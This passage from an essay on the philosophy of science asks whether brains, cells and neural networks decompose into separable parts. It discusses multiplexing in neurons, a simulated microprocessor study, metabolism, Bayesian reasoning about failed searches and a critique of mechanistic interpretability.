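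Burnston proposes a weaker standard, contextualism, which allows a part to do different jobs in different contexts. Under this standard, a brain is decomposable if we can say what each part does in a given context, and if the functions of different parts vary in different ways as the context changes.

One of his examples is MT, a visual area that neuroscientists long described as representing motion. About 94% of its cells respond to both motion and depth, and they can signal the depth of an object that isn't moving. Nobody can divide the area into a motion part and a depth part, because the same cells signal both. But we can still say which one they are signaling in a given experiment.

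Burnston's main case is multiplexing, in which the same cells carry different signals at different times or in different rhythms. The electrical activity around a group of cells rises and falls in waves. Suppose a cell fires ten times a second whether an animal sees something light or something dark, so its firing rate doesn't distinguish them. But if it fires at the peaks of the wave for dark and at the troughs for light, its timing does distinguish them, and other cells that follow the same wave can respond to the difference.

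In an experiment Burnston describes, Canolty and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys while the monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor by controlling their own brain activity. The same cells took part in both tasks, but the timing of their firing relative to a background wave followed a different repeatable pattern in each. Burnston concludes that the cells have two functions in two contexts, rather than no specific function.

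This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that complexity alone rules out decomposition. It doesn't show that every system is decomposable, and Burnston accepts that some may be too causally integrated to separate into parts even within a context. He also acknowledges that most of the multiplexing studies he discusses are correlational, although other researchers have impaired memory formation in rats by disrupting the synchrony between two brain areas.

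Contextualism could also make decomposition too easy. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation define about a million contexts. If each context required its own list of functions, the decomposition would be little more than a record of what the system did. Burnston proposes finding out which changes of context matter. For example, MT represents depth in both moving and stationary objects, so one description covers both.

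Burnston keeps the original parts and changes what counts as a function, whereas sparse dictionaries replace the parts. An investigator who fails to decompose a system may therefore have chosen the wrong units, or may have chosen the right units but wrongly expected each to do only one job.

### Mixed selectivity in the cortex

Many cells in the cortex have mixed selectivity, much like polysemantic neurons. Burnston reports that cells in frontal and perceptual areas respond to combinations of stimulus, action and context that vary with the task. He also cites a review of brain-imaging studies in which the average cortical area took part in at least nine types of task.

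Brain cells may respond to mixtures for reasons other than a shortage of space. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, whom Burnston cites, argue that mixing gives the activity of a group of cells more dimensions, which makes it more useful to the cells that read it. Suppose an animal must respond when exactly one of two lights is on. Cell A outputs 1 when the first light is on and 0 when it is off, and cell B does the same for the second light. A cell that only adds A and B correctly gives 1 for either light alone, but gives 2 instead of 0 when both are on. If a third cell, C, outputs 1 only when both lights are on, the reading cell can compute A + B − 2C, which is 1 for one light and 0 for none or both.

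We can read the state of each light from this group, but we can't change one light's signal in isolation. When both lights are on, all three cells output 1 and the answer is 0. If an experimenter silences only A, the answer becomes 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. If the first light really went off, C would fall silent too, and the answer would be 1. So which cells change when the first light goes off depends on whether the second light is on.

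One neuroscientist might call this group integrated, because the signals for the two lights aren't independent. Another might count "both lights" as a third feature and say each of the three features has its own cell. Recordings wouldn't settle the disagreement. Polysemantic neurons raise the same puzzle, but the success of dictionaries on language models doesn't show that the answer is the same in the brain.

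### A microprocessor with known parts

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a system whose parts nobody disputes, the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip that ran early computers such as the Apple I. Engineers explain the chip in terms of registers that hold numbers, an arithmetic unit that adds and subtracts them, and a decoder that turns instructions into control signals. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip while it started three video games, and asked whether standard analyses of brain data would lead to a similar explanation.

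They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the games happened to use differently, so an investigator would be wrong to conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

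Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none of them directly helped set it. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these closely matched real signals in the chip, its clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but the components didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

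The study is good evidence that standard methods can miss a decomposition that exists. As with neurons in superposition, part of the problem was the choice of unit, since an adder is a group of transistors. But none of these analyses would have led to a verdict of integration. They were more likely to suggest parts that weren't there, so the study is also a reason to be cautious about decompositions that seem successful.

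Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a game, which uses many operations at once. They also warn against generalizing too readily from chips to brains. Results from one chip can show that a method sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail on a brain or a language model.

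### Metabolism as a counterexample

The shift from a linear to an integrated model of metabolism went in the opposite direction from the story about neurons.

In the simplest model of how yeast turns sugar into alcohol, each enzyme changes one molecule into another and passes it to the next enzyme. But a step in the middle converts a coenzyme called NAD⁺ to NADH, and the last step, which produces the alcohol, converts it back. Blocking the last step therefore eventually stops the earlier one. The process also needs ADP, which it turns into ATP, the cell's main supply of energy. When the cell does work, it turns ATP back into ADP. A resting cell makes less ADP, which slows the breakdown of sugar.

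Biochemists found these connections by identifying the molecules that make one reaction depend on another, not by failing to find parts. A better method of dividing up the cell would not remove those dependencies. Bechtel (1986), in *Building interlevel pathways*, uses the history of the phosphate cycle to illustrate a similar point, that identifying functional units is an important part of an explanation but not the whole of it. Bruggeman et al. (2002) even describe the cell's biochemical network as operating as a sort of unit.

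However, metabolism is integrated only in the weak sense, because each enzyme still catalyses its own reaction. The case shows that better methods don't always lead to more separable models, but it doesn't show that a system can lack parts altogether.

White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that Bechtel and Richardson overstated how much trouble feedback causes for biochemists who study parts in isolation. He thinks what matters is whether a part follows the same causal law in isolation as in the cell. Suppose the rate of a reaction is always twice the amount of its ingredient. A biochemist can measure this in a test tube and then calculate what the reaction will do in a feedback loop. But if another molecule in the cell changes the rate to three times the amount, the calculation will be wrong even without feedback.

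White thinks the laws governing these reactions are highly sensitive to context, so studying isolated parts may often be unjustified. He therefore doesn't conclude that metabolism is easy to decompose. If he is right, the original reason for calling metabolism integrated was weaker than it seemed, but there may be a better one.

### How much a failure should count

A single decomposition refutes the claim that none exists, provided it passes suitable controls. Failing to find one doesn't prove the claim, even after many attempts.

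Failures can still be evidence. How strong they are depends on how likely the method would have been to fail if the system did have separable parts. Let I mean that the system is integrated, D that it is decomposable, and F that the search failed. Bayes' theorem gives

P(I | F) = P(F | I) P(I) / [P(F | I) P(I) + P(F | D) P(D)]

Suppose that I and D are equally likely before the search, and that a search of an integrated system has a 0.95 chance of failing. The chance isn't 1 because methods sometimes find parts that aren't there. If a search of the neurons in a decomposable system would also fail with probability 0.9, the probability of integration after a failure is

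0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The failure has hardly changed anything. If a decomposable system had only a 0.2 probability of producing a failure, the answer would be about 0.83. The answer also depends on the starting probability, as the table shows.

| Chance of failure if the system is decomposable | Starting at 0.2 | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
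| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Suppose someone inspects a network's neurons, finds no separable parts, and assigns a probability of 0.83 to the network being integrated. They assume that the inspection had only a 0.2 chance of missing the parts if the network was decomposable. Learning about superposition might persuade them that this chance was 0.9. Their probability should then fall to 0.51, close to what it was before the inspection. To go much lower, they would need positive evidence of separable parts. Researchers have found such evidence in some language models, but it is much weaker evidence about brains or cells.

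Repeating a weak test adds little evidence when the repeats can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a neuron-level study fails to find parts with probability 0.95 if the network is integrated and 0.9 if it has separable parts. Ten independent failures would then raise the probability of integration from 0.5 to about 0.63. But if superposition hides the parts from all ten studies, they aren't independent, and once the first has failed for that reason, the other nine add almost no evidence.

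*Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* explains why such failures tend to go together. Scientists can't search every possible explanation, so they narrow the search with assumptions, and it fails systematically where those assumptions are false. The chapter's example is DENDRAL, a program that identified organic molecules by generating every structure its chemical constraints allowed and comparing the predicted measurements with the data. It could search thoroughly within those constraints, but it was useless for anything but organic molecules.

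The starting probability is also open to dispute. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, repeat Herbert Simon's argument that evolved systems are likely to be nearly decomposable. Simon imagined two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One loses the whole unfinished watch each time, while the other builds stable sections and loses only the current one. If there is a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, the first would finish a 1,000-part watch in about 0.004% of attempts, while the second would finish a ten-part section in about 90%.

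Povich and Craver think similar reasoning applies to damage and repair, since a modular system can lose or replace one component without disturbing the others. But they also recognize that some mechanisms, such as regular networks of simple nodes, have no separable groups between the individual nodes and the whole. Training a neural network usually adjusts all its weights together, so Simon's argument gives only limited reason to expect separable parts in the network.

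### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a related argument about scientific theories in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the alternatives they have considered. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He concludes that present scientists have probably done the same, so ruling out the known alternatives is weak evidence for a fundamental theory.

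One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory that cells throughout the body send small particles to the reproductive organs. On this view, children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies produce the material that children inherit. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same line of hereditary material.

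An investigator can also reach a verdict of integration by ruling out neurons, groups of neurons and any other candidates they can think of, then concluding that nothing else could be a part. Stanford's argument gives them reason to doubt that their list of candidates was complete.

However, the neuron episode is a poor example of an alternative that nobody had conceived. Researchers had proposed looking at patterns across many units long before they had sparse autoencoders, as Smolensky did in 1988, but they lacked a practical way to find the right patterns. One successful recovery is also a small sample compared with Stanford's historical record, and it may be unrepresentative, because people are more likely to write about tools that recover a decomposition than about the many that recover nothing.

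Stanford's reasoning also applies to people who think they have found the right parts. Someone may later replace today's directions with units that nobody has considered. The missing alternative could also be an integrated model, like the one early biochemists overlooked while they were working with a separable one.

### Whether the argument makes integration unfalsifiable

Even if this reasoning means that nobody can ever be sure a network has no parts, the claim that it is integrated is still falsifiable, because one good decomposition would refute it. The claim that some decomposition exists risks becoming unfalsifiable, because after every failed search its defenders could say that a better tool will find the parts.

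They can avoid this by saying in advance which tools should succeed, and how well. If a method finds the parts in most comparable systems that have them, its failure on a new system should count against that system's decomposability. A defender who then appeals to an unknown kind of part needs a reason to expect one, because the mere possibility that it exists doesn't cancel the evidence.

Investigators can sometimes do better than trying one division after another. Ten neurons can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, so a computer could test them all. With 20 neurons, the number rises to about 5 × 10¹³, which is already impractical, and even a plane has infinitely many sets of directions.

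A proof can cover infinitely many possibilities at once. Suppose a system's output f is 1 when inputs x and y are both 1, and 0 otherwise. We want to know whether two separate contributions, g(x) and h(y), could add up to this output. For any such sum,

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

must be zero, because every contribution appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the actual system it is 1. So no choice of g and h can work exactly, however ingenious it is. Four errors must make up the difference of 1, so at least one of them must be 0.25 or larger. No additive decomposition can therefore meet a tolerance of 0.1 on all four inputs.

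This verdict doesn't depend on a failed search, but it covers only one kind of decomposition. A single component that detects when both inputs are present would explain the system perfectly.

### Whether interpretability's record shows real complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the opposite lesson from the record of interpretability research. They think researchers keep failing because large networks are complex systems, with countless weak nonlinear interactions, and can't easily be reduced to simple mechanisms. On this view, blaming the tools again only puts off the obvious conclusion that the networks themselves are the obstacle.

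They cite feature visualization, which often found neurons with unrelated responses. Some saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have different meanings on different datasets. Months of work on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla produced a partial explanation of how it did one task, and the components identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

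Failures of several different methods are better evidence of integration than repeated failures of one. If five independent methods were each 1.5 times as likely to fail on an integrated network as on a decomposable one, their failures would raise a 50% chance of integration to about 88%. But many of these methods look for units with meanings people recognize, so they could easily fail for the same reason. And if a saliency map looks much the same for a trained network and a randomized one, it depends little on what the trained network learned, so its failure is evidence about the method.

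Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that nobody could compress a terabyte-scale model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps less than a kilobyte, because that would be about a billionfold reduction. They are probably right that no paragraph will explain a whole model, but this doesn't mean the model is integrated. A telephone directory is also hard to compress, yet its entries are completely separable. People use it without memorizing it, and someone could use a long catalogue of a network's parts in the same way.

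Saying that a complex whole is more than the sum of its parts doesn't help either, because that is true of any mechanism whose organization matters. Povich and Craver point out that two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, which neither could do alone. It is a separate claim that nobody can predict the whole from what is currently known about the parts, and another that the parts and their organization don't explain it.

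The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend in AI Frontiers also relies on some separability. Representation engineering studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest or to remove dangerous knowledge. Such changes are useful only if they leave most of the model's other abilities intact. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore objecting more to starting with neurons and circuits than to decomposition in general.

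Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule covers, and that explanations tend to leave these out. The less common latents in sparse dictionaries do vary more between training runs, and circuit studies have explained only some of the prompts they examined. A network might have separable parts for common tasks but handle unusual ones in a much more integrated way. The evidence so far is compatible with this, but we would also expect the same evidence if the methods had too little data on rare features.

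### What a well-supported verdict would report

The most important number in the Bayesian calculation is the probability that the method would fail to find parts in a system that has them. Investigators rarely know this probability, but they can estimate it by running the method on systems that resemble the target and have known parts. Some of these systems should have parts that don't line up with individual neurons. Otherwise, a method that works only when they line up would score well.

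Suppose researchers build 50 such networks, and their method finds the parts in 40. The estimated chance of missing them is 0.2. The researchers also need networks that have no separable parts of the relevant kind, perhaps designed so that a proof like the one above applies. If the method finds nothing in 38 out of 40 of these, its estimated chance of finding nothing in an integrated network is about 0.95. These results would justify the figure of 0.83 if the starting odds were even and the test networks were similar enough to the target.

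A report of a negative result should therefore include:

- **The candidate parts.** The report should name them and say whether it allows a part to have different functions in different contexts.
- **The tolerance and the inputs.** The report should say how much error it accepts, and on which inputs.
- **The controls.** These should include random networks, random dictionaries and, if possible, a sparse network trained on the same task.
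- **The results on systems with known parts.** These should give both the number of parts the method missed and the number it wrongly reported.
- **The interactions found.** Identifying what makes one component depend on another, as biochemists did with coenzymes, is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search.

The estimates would still be uncertain. With 40 successes in 50 tests, the true chance of missing the parts could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which alone would put the probability of integration between about 0.74 and 0.90. A bigger problem is that researchers know all the parts of only small or artificial networks, and a method that works on those may fail much more often on a large language model.
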